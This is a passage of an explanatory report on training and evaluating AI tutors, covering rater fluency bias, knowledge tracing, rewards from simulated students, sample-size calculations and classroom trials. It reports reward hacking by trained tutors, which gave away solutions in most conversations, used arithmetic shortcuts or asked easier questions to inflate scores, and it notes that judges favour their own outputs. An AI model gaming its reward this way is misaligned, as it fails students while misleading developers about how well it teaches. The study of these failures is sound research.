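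Teachers may be swayed by fluency too. Nine of the 25 items in Google's criteria concern how a tutor presents information, including whether its replies are "clear and easy to follow". The items are reasonable, because beginners need clear replies, but the polished explanation of fractions would score well on most of them. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that typing errors made their human tutors seem less engaging.

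Experts can also be wrong about which methods work, as mathematics teachers were about worked examples and Asher and colleagues were about guiding questions. If developers put a mistaken belief into their criteria, the trained tutor will apply it to every student. Google tries to avoid favouring one method by penalising both tutors that give answers too quickly and tutors that withhold information unproductively. The rater still has to decide which of these a tutor has done, often without knowing whether the student could have found the answer alone.

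The tutors in the UK trial had better evidence for that decision because they could see how a real student was responding. Each of their 926 changes also records a preference for the tutor's version over LearnLM's draft. A developer could train a model on those pairs to teach it when to stop asking questions. They would then need to test whether this helped students who used the retrained model without a tutor checking its messages.

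## Can a model be trained on predicted or simulated learning?

Teachers who compare two answers judge how good the teaching looks, which doesn't guarantee that students learn from it. Rewarding the learning itself would be more direct, but tuning needs thousands of scored answers, and few developers could test students a week after each one. Several research groups have therefore used models in place of students. Some of these models predict whether a student's next reply will be correct. Others play a student who talks to the tutor and then tries the problem. In a related method, a rater still judges the answer, but only after seeing what it led to.

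### Knowledge tracing

Practice software has long had to estimate what a student knows from their right and wrong answers, which researchers call knowledge tracing. The classic version, published by Corbett and Anderson in 1994, keeps a probability of mastery for each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose the software puts the chance that a student can divide by a fraction at 40%. Students who have the skill still slip 10% of the time, and students who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the chance of mastery becomes

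0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

After a wrong answer it falls to 0.08. The full method then adds a little for what the student learned from the attempt.

A correct reply to a tutor's leading question is weak evidence that a student has learned anything. If a hint is so strong that 80% of students without the skill would answer correctly, the same correct answer raises the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.43.

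A student's knowledge is also harder to trace in conversations than in exercises. The evidence is buried in free text, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of 88 studies of AI tutoring. Newer systems use a language model to read the conversation and estimate the student's mastery of each skill that the tutor's latest question requires. They average these estimates to predict the chance that the student will reply correctly.

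### Rewarding a correct next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, turned that prediction into a training signal. They took conversations about mathematics word problems and collected four possible replies at each of the tutor's turns: one from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and one each from two small Llama models. A knowledge-tracing model predicted the chance, y, that the student would answer correctly next. GPT-4o marked each reply from 1 to 10 against a teaching rubric, which covered accuracy, hints, encouragement and holding back the final answer. The two were combined like this:

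score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here r is GPT-4o's mark rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ was normally 0.5, which weights the two equally. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring reply became the preferred answer in a training pair. The researchers first trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then tuned it with DPO on 9,662 of these pairs.

In one test conversation, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student says Chloe makes $60 profit on each dozen, forgetting to subtract the $50 she paid. The last column below shows the formula's result after dividing GPT-4o's marks by ten.

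| Tutor | Reply, in brief | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | It isn't $60 profit, because she had to buy them. Try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Half a dozen cost her $25, so she makes $5 on each. Recalculate the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Tuned model | Let's find what half a dozen cost her. What is $50 divided by 2? | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

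Training would have paired the first two replies, with GPT-4o's as the preferred one. The tuned model's reply scores highest because it asks the easiest question. This may be good tutoring, since a lost student often needs a smaller step. But a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding that profit is what remains after costs, and the reward would be just as high if the step taught nothing. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tuned model raised its predicted scores mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps, though most of its questions required more than simple arithmetic.

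Across the test conversations, the predicted chance of a correct student answer was 65% with the tuned model, 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the tuned model's teaching almost as highly as its own (9.37 and 9.40). Two university students, who compared replies at 50 points in the conversations, also ranked the tuned model best on average. But when they ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, they hardly agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the knowledge-tracing model (0.08).

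No real students used the tutor, and GPT-3.5 had played the students in the original conversations with human tutors. When one turn got a correct reply and another got a wrong one, the knowledge-tracing model gave the first turn a higher chance of a correct reply 76% of the time. That figure measures how well the model predicts GPT-3.5's replies, and GPT-3.5 may make different mistakes from a child.

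### Rewarding a solved problem

A tutor rewarded for each reply separately has no reason to ask a question that pays off three turns later. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, therefore scored whole conversations. Their tutor, a small Qwen model, talked for up to 16 turns with a small Llama model playing the student, about problems that the Llama model solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. The simulated student then made several attempts at the problem. A larger Qwen model judged whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its help was constructive. The reward was

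reward = share of attempts solved − λ × penalty

The penalty is 1 if any judgement is a rejection and 0 otherwise. Suppose one tutor reveals the answer and the student then solves the problem on every attempt, while another asks questions and the student solves it on 40% of attempts. With λ at 0.75, the first tutor's reward is 0.25 and the second's is 0.40. Setting λ to 0 raises the first tutor's reward to 1 and leaves the second's at 0.40.

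For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations. Training made the tutor more likely to give the replies it had used in conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to give the replies it had used in the others. The tutor then held new conversations, so it learned from its own latest behaviour instead of a fixed set of examples. The table gives results on 500 new problems.

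| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
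| GPT-4o | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution in nearly nine conversations out of ten. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this and lowered the solve rate by only 5.3 points, so the simulated student could solve many of the problems without being told the answer. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with a penalty of 1, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter. Tutors trained with a low penalty also used shortcuts, such as asking the student to add two numbers whose sum was the answer.

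The simulated student retries the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the test measures performance rather than retention or transfer. The Llama model playing the student does not change during the conversation, so without the transcript it would do no better on the next problem than before. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a delayed transfer test would be the true measure of learning.

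LearnLM barely raised the simulated student's solve rate. But in the UK trial, real students did at least as well on the next topic after chatting with a version of LearnLM as after chatting with human tutors. The settings differed a lot: tutors checked every message in the UK trial, and the simulated student faced harder problems. Still, a developer who chose a tutor by simulated solve rate would have rejected LearnLM, perhaps wrongly.

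### Judging an answer after its consequences

Liang and colleagues trained a model on later judgements, and it gave shoppers much better advice. They call their method hindsight simulation. A language model generates the outcome of each simulated purchase. An AI judge then compares two conversations, and its choices become the data for DPO or a reward model. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons in each of three settings. In one, a simulated student wanted advice on which course to take. As with shopping, training on immediate judgements raised immediate satisfaction but led to worse choices, while training on later judgements led to better ones.

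Liang and colleagues argue that a judge who rates an answer straight away has to predict what will follow, and the answer itself can distort that prediction. A model can then earn a higher reward by making people too optimistic. If the judge sees the outcome before rating, exaggeration no longer raises the reward. They argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, provided the errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

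That condition is hard to meet in teaching. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant claims, so the simulation could look it up in a table of features. What a student knows next week depends on the explanation itself, so a simulation would have to predict the explanation's effect. If it wrongly predicted that students remember more from polished explanations, the judge would see inflated test scores and reward polish again. The course-advice setting doesn't test this, because it concerned which course to choose, not what anyone learned in it.

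Instead of simulating the outcome, a developer could ask the same person to judge the answer again later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation, and again when a related email suggests that the user may have acted on the answer. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of all the conversations the extension recorded, 69% were about homework.

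| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |

Later judgements differed from immediate ones and were usually less favourable. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. But another, working on a school project, raised their ratings of relevance and accuracy after reading some papers on the subject.

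Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and a result that close to the threshold could easily be chance when researchers test several qualities. The fall in clarity is more relevant to fluency because it suggests that answers seem clearer on first reading than they do later. This fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068) even though every change was downward, presumably because the test compared eight people rather than 71 ratings.

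Nobody tested what these users had learned, so we don't know whether their second ratings were a better guide to learning than their first. The extension also shows the original answer when it asks for the second rating. In the word-pair experiments by Nelson and Dunlosky, waiting made people's predictions far more accurate only if they couldn't see the answer. A version for students could ask them to divide 3/4 by 2/5 before it showed them the explanation again, which would give them some evidence of whether the explanation had worked.

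### Simulated beginners who know too much

A language model that plays a beginner has usually learned the material already. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this the competence paradox. During training, a simulated student may therefore solve a problem using knowledge that the tutor didn't supply. Suppose the student is meant to believe that 3 ÷ 1/4 is 3/4 but drops the belief at the first sign of doubt. The tutor would then get as much reward for asking "Are you sure?" as for asking the question about quarter-pizzas.

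*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied this problem in conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile that set out what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. The researchers classified departures from these profiles in 130 conversations where human reviewers had found at least one. The most common departure was showing knowledge the pupil shouldn't have had, which accounted for 67% of departures in a subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. These figures don't show how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles, since every conversation in the sample contained a departure.

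The researchers then asked several models the teacher's question from some of these cases again. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupils in both lessons, broke the profile on 62% of tries when it saw only the question and on 88% when it also saw the earlier conversation. In the science lesson, the figures were 22% and 37%. A developer who checks a simulated student with single questions may therefore overestimate how well it will stay in role with a tutor. More capable models generally broke the profile less often. Having GPT-5.5 reason for longer didn't help consistently, and in conversations it made the problem slightly worse.

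### Comparing simulated and real students

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated and real students, using about 2,000 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi's mathematics platform. For each student reply, a simulated student read the chat up to that point and wrote its own reply, which the researchers compared with the real one. They took the prompt for one simulated student almost unchanged from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but gave it to GPT-4.1 instead of a small Llama model.

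| Simulated student | Same kind of reply | Right or wrong when the real student was | Same mistake as the real student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the borrowed prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning about how to sound like a student | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Small Llama model tuned on real chats | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the real student behaved | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |

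The last column covers only the turns where the real student made a mistake. GPT-4.1 with the borrowed prompt made the same mistake in about one in 45 of those turns. It scored fairly well in the previous column mainly because it answered correctly most of the time, as real students did more often than not. Tuning on real chats made the replies more lifelike in other ways and brought the estimated change in the student's mastery after each reply closer to that of real students. But it hardly helped the model reproduce students' mistakes, and even a model that had read a summary of the real student's behaviour reproduced fewer than one in five.

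Students are unpredictable, so no simulation could match every reply, and nobody knows how high these scores could go. A simulated student might also be useful if its mistakes are believable, even when they differ from the ones a particular child made. But if the simulated student is usually right, a tutor trained on it gets little practice at helping students who are wrong, such as one who thinks 3 ÷ 1/4 is 3/4.

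### Simulated students built from real records

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training a small model on the records of many learners and then on those of one learner at a time. They simulated 60 learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. The simulated chess players chose the same next move as the real player 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when it imitated the same people. The advantage was small in mathematics, where the simulated students matched 63.8% of the real students' multiple-choice answers, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4.

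Yang and colleagues also measured how simulated learners respond to teaching. After a tutor's guidance, the simulated mathematics students corrected 92% of their wrong answers, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. They count a higher figure as better, but they compared each new answer with the correct one, not with what a real student answered after the same guidance. For chess and mathematics, they had no real students' responses to the guidance, because a language model had written it for the study. A simulated student who learned instantly from everything would get a perfect score. In the UK trial of LearnLM, real students corrected 65% of their answers after a written hint. The questions and the help were different, so that doesn't prove that the simulated students learn too easily, but Yang and colleagues' measure couldn't detect it if they did.

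As a trial run, Yang and colleagues used their simulated player to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a real player's bad move, the simulated player chose again, and a chess engine measured how much better the new move was. Eight competitive players then rated comments from three tutors.

| How the tutor was trained | Comments without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
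|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded through GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded through the simulated player, with extra checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The extra checks lowered the reward for comments that misdescribed the board or departed from the intended teaching style. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 had no such checks, and their absence may explain much of its lower accuracy and fit. The raters judged only the comments, and the study didn't test whether reading them improved anyone's chess.

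### When the student and the judge share a bias

Adak and colleagues warn of circularity between simulated students and AI judges. In the 2025 study by Scarlatos and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate replies, marked all of them and later marked the finished tutor. It rated its own replies slightly above the tuned model's, while the two human raters put the tuned model ahead. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own work. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues took more care, using a model from a different company to check for leaked answers in the final test. But the same Llama model played the student in both training and the test, so their tutor may have learned what works on that one model.

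A bias towards fluency would be harder to notice. If a simulated student does better after polished explanations than real students do, and the judge also marks polish as good teaching, both scores will rise during training. A developer could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the tutor is teaching better. Testing the tutor on a simulated student from another model family would expose some shortcuts, but language models are trained on much the same text and may share the bias, so only real students' results can show whether the teaching has improved.

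### Which of these tutors have taught anyone?

| Work | What training rewarded | Who played the student | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Predicted correct reply, plus a rubric | GPT-3.5, in the original chats | Two university students compared its replies |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Solving the problem, minus a penalty | A small Llama model | None took part |
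| Yang and colleagues | A better chess move, plus two checks | A model trained on real players' games | Eight chess players rated its comments |
| Liang and colleagues | Judgements made after a simulated outcome | A larger Llama model, as the customer | 100 people took its shopping advice |

Only Liang and colleagues measured what happened to people who used the trained model, and their model wasn't a tutor. Such measurements are rare in the field. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, ten measured what people learned, and only one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. The review does describe a success by Chung and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning in a high-school course for five months to choose students' practice problems, but not to explain them. Students scored higher on a final exam without AI when the system chose their problems than when the problems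 came in a fixed order.

The tutors in the table from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues would make a good test of simulated learning, because they differ only in λ. The simulated student solved more problems with the tutor that nearly always gave the solution than with one that seldom did. Researchers could randomly assign real students to one of these two tutors, then test them alone a week later. If the students remembered more after using the tutor that seldom gave the solution, then choosing a tutor by the simulated solve rate would have meant choosing the one that taught them less.

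## How hard is it to measure what people later know, and to train on it?

Researchers could randomly give each student either the question about quarter-pizzas or the polished explanation, then test everyone a week later to see which group remembers more. The design is simple, but it needs far more students than most studies of AI tutoring have had.

### How many students a comparison needs

Students' scores vary for many reasons besides the answer they read, so the two averages would differ a little even if both answers taught equally well. With n students in each group, the typical size of this chance difference (its standard error) is √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when an effect is real. The true effect, d, then has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the 5% significance level, and another 0.84 so that bad luck hides the effect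 only one time in five. Rearranging gives

students per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect | Students per group | With a good pretest | Assigning whole classes, no pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 SD | 99 | about 50 | about 450 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | about 200 | about 1,800 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | about 800 | about 7,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | about 3,200 | about 28,900 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students. Testing students before the lesson reduces the number needed, because it accounts for differences that already existed between them. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the final test, they explain 49% of the variation in final scores (0.7 squared), so the experiment needs only 51% as many students.

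Schools often can't give students in the same room different tutors, so researchers assign whole classes instead. Classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike, which means that each extra student in a class adds less information. The number of students grows by a factor of

1 + (class size − 1) × share of variation that lies between classes

With 25 students in each class and 15% of the variation between classes, the required sample size grows by a factor of 4.6. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD then takes about 72 classes in each group.

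Because the trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone assigned whole classes, its 1,423 students gave an estimate only as precise as roughly 300 students assigned one by one would have given.

Most studies are much smaller. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with ChatGPT, with typical groups of 35 to 37 students. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 SD or more. The measured difference must be at least 0.46 SD to be statistically significant, so published effects of AI tutoring may be inflated in the same way as those in the small studies of student ratings.

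### Two minutes of a rater's time

A rater can compare two answers in perhaps two minutes. Suppose we instead compare them by how much students learn, and each student spends 10 minutes with one answer and 20 minutes on a later test. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would take 786 students and nearly 400 hours of their time, about 12,000 times as long as the rater needs. Scarlatos and colleagues tuned their tutor on 9,662 pairs of replies, and comparing every pair this way would take 7.6 million students.

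Training doesn't require certainty about each pair, however, because it pools many noisy judgements. A developer could have one student read each answer and prefer the answer whose reader scored higher. If one answer teaches 0.2 SD more, its reader would score higher 56% of the time. If a rater could pick the answer that teaches more 73% of the time, which is how often Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another, each of the rater's choices would be worth about 21 student comparisons, or 21 hours of students' time. If the difference were only 0.05 SD, each choice would be worth more than 300 comparisons.

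That calculation assumes that raters are right more often than not. If they consistently prefer the answer that teaches less, collecting more of their choices reinforces the mistake, and only the slow, expensive comparisons correct it.

It is also hard to tell how much each answer contributed to a test score. A student might read 300 answers over a term and then take one exam. If replacing 300 explanations with guiding questions raised the exam score by 0.2 SD, each replacement would contribute less than 0.001 SD on average. Detecting the effect of a single replacement would take about 35 million students per group.

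Researchers can avoid this by giving each student the same style of answer all term. They then need only 393 students per group to detect the 0.2 SD difference, but they learn which style is better overall, not when to use it. They can also match test questions to lessons. If a student gets guiding questions about fractions and explanations about percentages, separate scores for the two topics are more informative than one score for the whole exam. Some developers instead reward the model after each reply. Adak and colleagues write that these frequent rewards are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to exploit, while later outcomes are closer to what students learn but noisier.

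### What most tutoring studies measure

Given these difficulties, few researchers understandably test learning. In their review, Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners each could support.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| One component or reply works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching looks good to human or AI judges | 49 |
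| A student, real or simulated, does better on the task or in the conversation | 17 |
| Real people learn | 9 |
| Real people transfer what they learned or retain it after a delay | 1 |

Some of the 78 studies in the first three rows built a simulated student or tested an AI judge and weren't trying to show that anyone learned, so being in those rows isn't necessarily a failing. The 34 studies that reported some outcome for a student or a task are a fairer comparison. Ten of those measured human learning, and only one measured transfer or delayed retention.

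The ranking reflects the conclusions a study can support, not how well the researchers ran it. It covers only the literature that Adak and colleagues collected. The 88 don't include the Turkish trial of GPT-4 or the UK trial of LearnLM, both of which tested real students. Adding them would change little, though, because neither included a test weeks later.

A tutor can also do well on the middle rows of the table but not on the lower ones. Adak and colleagues describe a tutor called Ruffle&Riley that engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant advantage on a test soon afterwards.

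### The one study with a delayed test

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the only study in the last row, comes close to comparing the polished explanation with guided steps. In March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 spent a mathematics class on NUMI, a practice website the researchers built. The students were in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial, and the sixth-grade topics included dividing fractions.

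All students watched videos and did exercises. After a mistake, half of them saw a worked solution, while the other half went through the steps with an AI tutor. The tutor could also help them start a problem by asking which of two first steps was right. Separately, the researchers assigned half of all students to a mastery rule, under which they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They expected this rule to give students a reason to use the tutor properly, since copying one answer wouldn't get them through the next question.

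About a week later, 90% of the students took an in-class test of four new questions, two on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that only other students had practised. The difference between their scores on the two pairs measures what the session added. For students with neither the AI nor the mastery rule, it was 0.108 of a question, which is small but clearly above zero.

| Measure | Effect of the mastery rule, without AI | Effect of AI, with the mastery rule |
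|---|---|---|
| Questions completed in the first exercise | +4.6 | −2.9 |
| Minutes spent on that exercise | +6.7 | +1.2 |
| Students who got three in a row right | +28.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Gap between practised and unpractised questions a week later | −0.01 | +0.03 |

Students under the mastery rule practised more and were about twice as likely to get three questions in a row right, but a week later they remembered no more. Students with the AI tutor answered fewer questions and were no more likely to get three in a row right, but if anything they remembered slightly more. Anyone judging only by the session would have chosen the mastery rule and dropped the AI tutor.

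The evidence for the tutor is weak, however. The clearest result comes from the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor answered the matching test question correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who saw worked solutions (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question about the unpractised topic. Without the mastery rule, the tutor didn't help.

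A gain of 3.1 points on one question is about 0.06 SD. By the formula above, reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 3,800 students per group. This study was very large for the field, but it had only about 1,600 students in each of the groups compared here.

### What can distort the comparison

A good test of learning needs more than a delay. The NUMI test used new questions of the same type as the practice questions, so it measured retention more than transfer. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, guiding questions had an advantage only on problems similar to those practised.

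The measured effect also depends on who wrote the test. If researchers' own tests inflate effects two to four times, as Kraft reports, that lead of 0.24 SD would shrink to 0.06 to 0.12 SD on a broad state test, about what the Khanmigo trial found with standardised scores.

Groups often spend different amounts of time studying, as they did in Asher and colleagues' experiment. Extra time doesn't guarantee extra learning. At NUMI, the mastery rule added almost seven minutes to the first exercise but produced no gain a week later. Whether it is fairer to compare learning in a fixed time or learning per problem depends on the question. A school with 50-minute lessons wants to know what students learn in 50 minutes, while a researcher studying a style of teaching may want to know what they learn per problem.

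Students given equal class time can still cover different amounts of material. Under the mastery rule, 56% of students reached NUMI's second exercise, compared with 78% of students without the rule. Oreopoulos and colleagues therefore treat results from the second exercise with caution, since those results reflect both how well students learned and whether they reached the exercise.

Dropout can create a false difference between groups. If the weakest 10% of one group skipped the final test and nobody in the other group did, the first group's average would rise by about 0.2 SD without anyone having learned more. The groups in the NUMI study took the delayed test at similar rates, so dropout is unlikely to have had this effect there.

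Students may also use AI during the test. At Middlebury, excluding the students who admitted to this nearly halved the measured immediate benefit of AI, and researchers can't exclude those who didn't admit it. A supervised exam on paper avoids the problem but makes a later test harder to arrange.

A tutor's measured effect depends on what the comparison group had. At NUMI, both groups had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, so the difference between them comes from the AI tutor. The Khanmigo and Sierra Leone trials had no such matched group. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't gives even weaker evidence. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November, cites international test data in which students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points (around 0.2 SD) lower in science than those who didn't. Andreas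 Schleicher of the OECD, who wrote about the data, cautions that it doesn't show that chatbots caused the gap. Students who were already struggling may ask chatbots for more help.

Finally, an experiment can't measure the effect of a tutor that students don't use. If only a third of students use a tutor that raises users' scores by 0.2 SD, the average effect falls to 0.067 SD and the experiment needs nine times as many students. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, the reading tutor that children in two districts used for a few minutes a week. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, said the children never came close to using it enough to find out whether it worked. It is useful for a developer to learn that students avoid a tutor, but the developer still won't know whether the tutor's answers are any good.

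### Five months of Python in Taipei

The trial by Chung and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to connect training with a real exam. High-school students in Taipei took a Python course from January to June 2025, with video lectures, practice problems and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half of the students got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem for the other half.

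The algorithm needed an estimate of each student's skill. Marking answers right or wrong helped little, because hardly anyone solved a problem on the first try, and students kept trying until they did. A language model read their attempts and counted only those that made a real change to the program, not typo fixes or repeated submissions. A falling count meant the student was improving.

The researchers described that improvement with a formula. Each student starts out needing a certain number of serious attempts and moves towards a personal minimum. Every solved problem shrinks the remaining gap:

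new gap = old gap × exp(−s × (1.2 + difficulty))

Here s is how fast the student learns, from 0.1 to 0.5, and difficulty runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The right level is medium once the gap has shrunk to 60% of its original size, hard at 40% and very hard at 20%. Suppose a student starts at five attempts and has a minimum of one. If s is 0.2, each easy problem shrinks the gap by 21%, so the student is ready for a medium problem after three. If s is 0.1, the student needs five easy problems to reach that point.

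The algorithm earned a reward of 1 for choosing the right level and lost 0.25 for every level it was off. Before each problem, it simulated how the student might progress over the next ten problems and picked the difficulty with the highest expected total reward. It also used what students wrote to the chatbot, because someone who asked for explanations was probably learning faster than someone who asked for answers.

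The researchers based this reward on their view that students learn most from problems that match their skill, and they set its thresholds by hand using data from a small pilot. The trial measured real learning to test the teaching method, but the reward used to train it did not include exam results. The algorithm also did not change what the chatbot said. Both groups had the same chatbot, with instructions not to give direct answers until students had made an effort.

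Students took the exam in person, on paper and without devices. Those whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher (plausible range about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion is based on yearly progress on broad tests, whereas this exam covered one course.

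The analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The rest dropped out, were suspected of cheating or followed a version of the programme that wasn't comparable. The two groups lost students at similar rates. But 770 is only about half the number the formula gives for an effect of 0.15 SD without a pretest, so a repeat of the trial could easily find a smaller effect. All the students had volunteered, according to The Hechinger Report. They could also earn a certificate that counted towards college applications, so they had more reason to persist than most chatbot users.

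Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the algorithm's students spent more time and made more attempts on them, which seems to explain their gain. This isn't certain, because keen students may both work longer and score higher. But it fits the Khanmigo results, in which practice mattered more than chatting with the tutor.

Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement. All the versions withheld direct answers, so the experiment didn't compare giving explanations with asking questions. It could also have missed a small effect, because the 770 students were split across the versions. Still, the result suggests that changing which problems students practise may improve their scores more than changing the wording of the help.

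Such trials are also slow. The course lasted five months, and GPT-4o was out of date by the time the results appeared in 2026. If a developer waited for the exam before adjusting a model, few people would still be using that model.

### OpenAI's trial and its measurement suite

ChatGPT's study mode uses written instructions, not separate training, to make the model guide students and check their understanding. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports OpenAI's own trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

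In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had reduced their study time. If the three groups were equal in size, comparing both versions of study mode with the control group would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.34 SD, or 0.25 SD with a good pretest. A gain the size of the one in Taipei would probably have gone undetected in either subject.

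The trial also doesn't show whether guiding students works better than giving them answers. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so some or all of the gain in microeconomics might have come from having any AI to ask. Students took the exams after a single study session, and OpenAI concludes that the important question is whether such gains last.

OpenAI has since built the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. Automatic classifiers find moments in conversations where a student is learning something. Graders then score whether the student achieved their aim and how well the model taught. Other graders track signs such as persistence in the same student over months. Separate standard tests measure memory, critical thinking and creativity, and schools can add exam scores and attendance. OpenAI wants to use the results to study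 its models and to improve them.

Most of these measures describe conversations rather than what students can do alone. A high score for persistence may be correlated with learning, but a grader can easily reward something that only looks like good teaching, as the AI judges discussed earlier did. Whether the suite is better than ratings depends on how well its scores predict results on the exams.

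The main place to find out is Estonia, where OpenAI and its partners are studying the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. If researchers could assign that many students individually to two versions of a tutor, they could detect a difference as small as 0.04 SD. Assigning whole schools instead would make the study less precise.

The first-year figures from Estonia's national programme don't include learning results. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, 794 of 828 teachers surveyed had used AI in their work, and those who estimated the time it saved reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. The 182 students who rated their learning app gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and the share unlikely to recommend it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who were enthusiastic about it.

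Nobody yet knows whether tuning the app on those ratings would help, because students might dislike an app either for teaching badly or for making them work. OpenAI accepts in its report that account activations, usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that the supplier can't refuse.

SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes OpenAI's wider research network, which is meant to continue as new models replace old ones. OpenAI calls the existing evidence "early and mixed" and says some questions may take years to answer. It plans to run shorter studies alongside the long ones to get earlier signals.

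### Quick measures that predict later ones

Medicine has the same difficulty when it takes years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Researchers may instead measure blood pressure as a surrogate, meaning a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. For an AI tutor, a surrogate could be a short test the next day, taken without help, on a fraction problem the student hasn't seen. The developer would train on the test scores and check whether they still predicted scores on a later exam.

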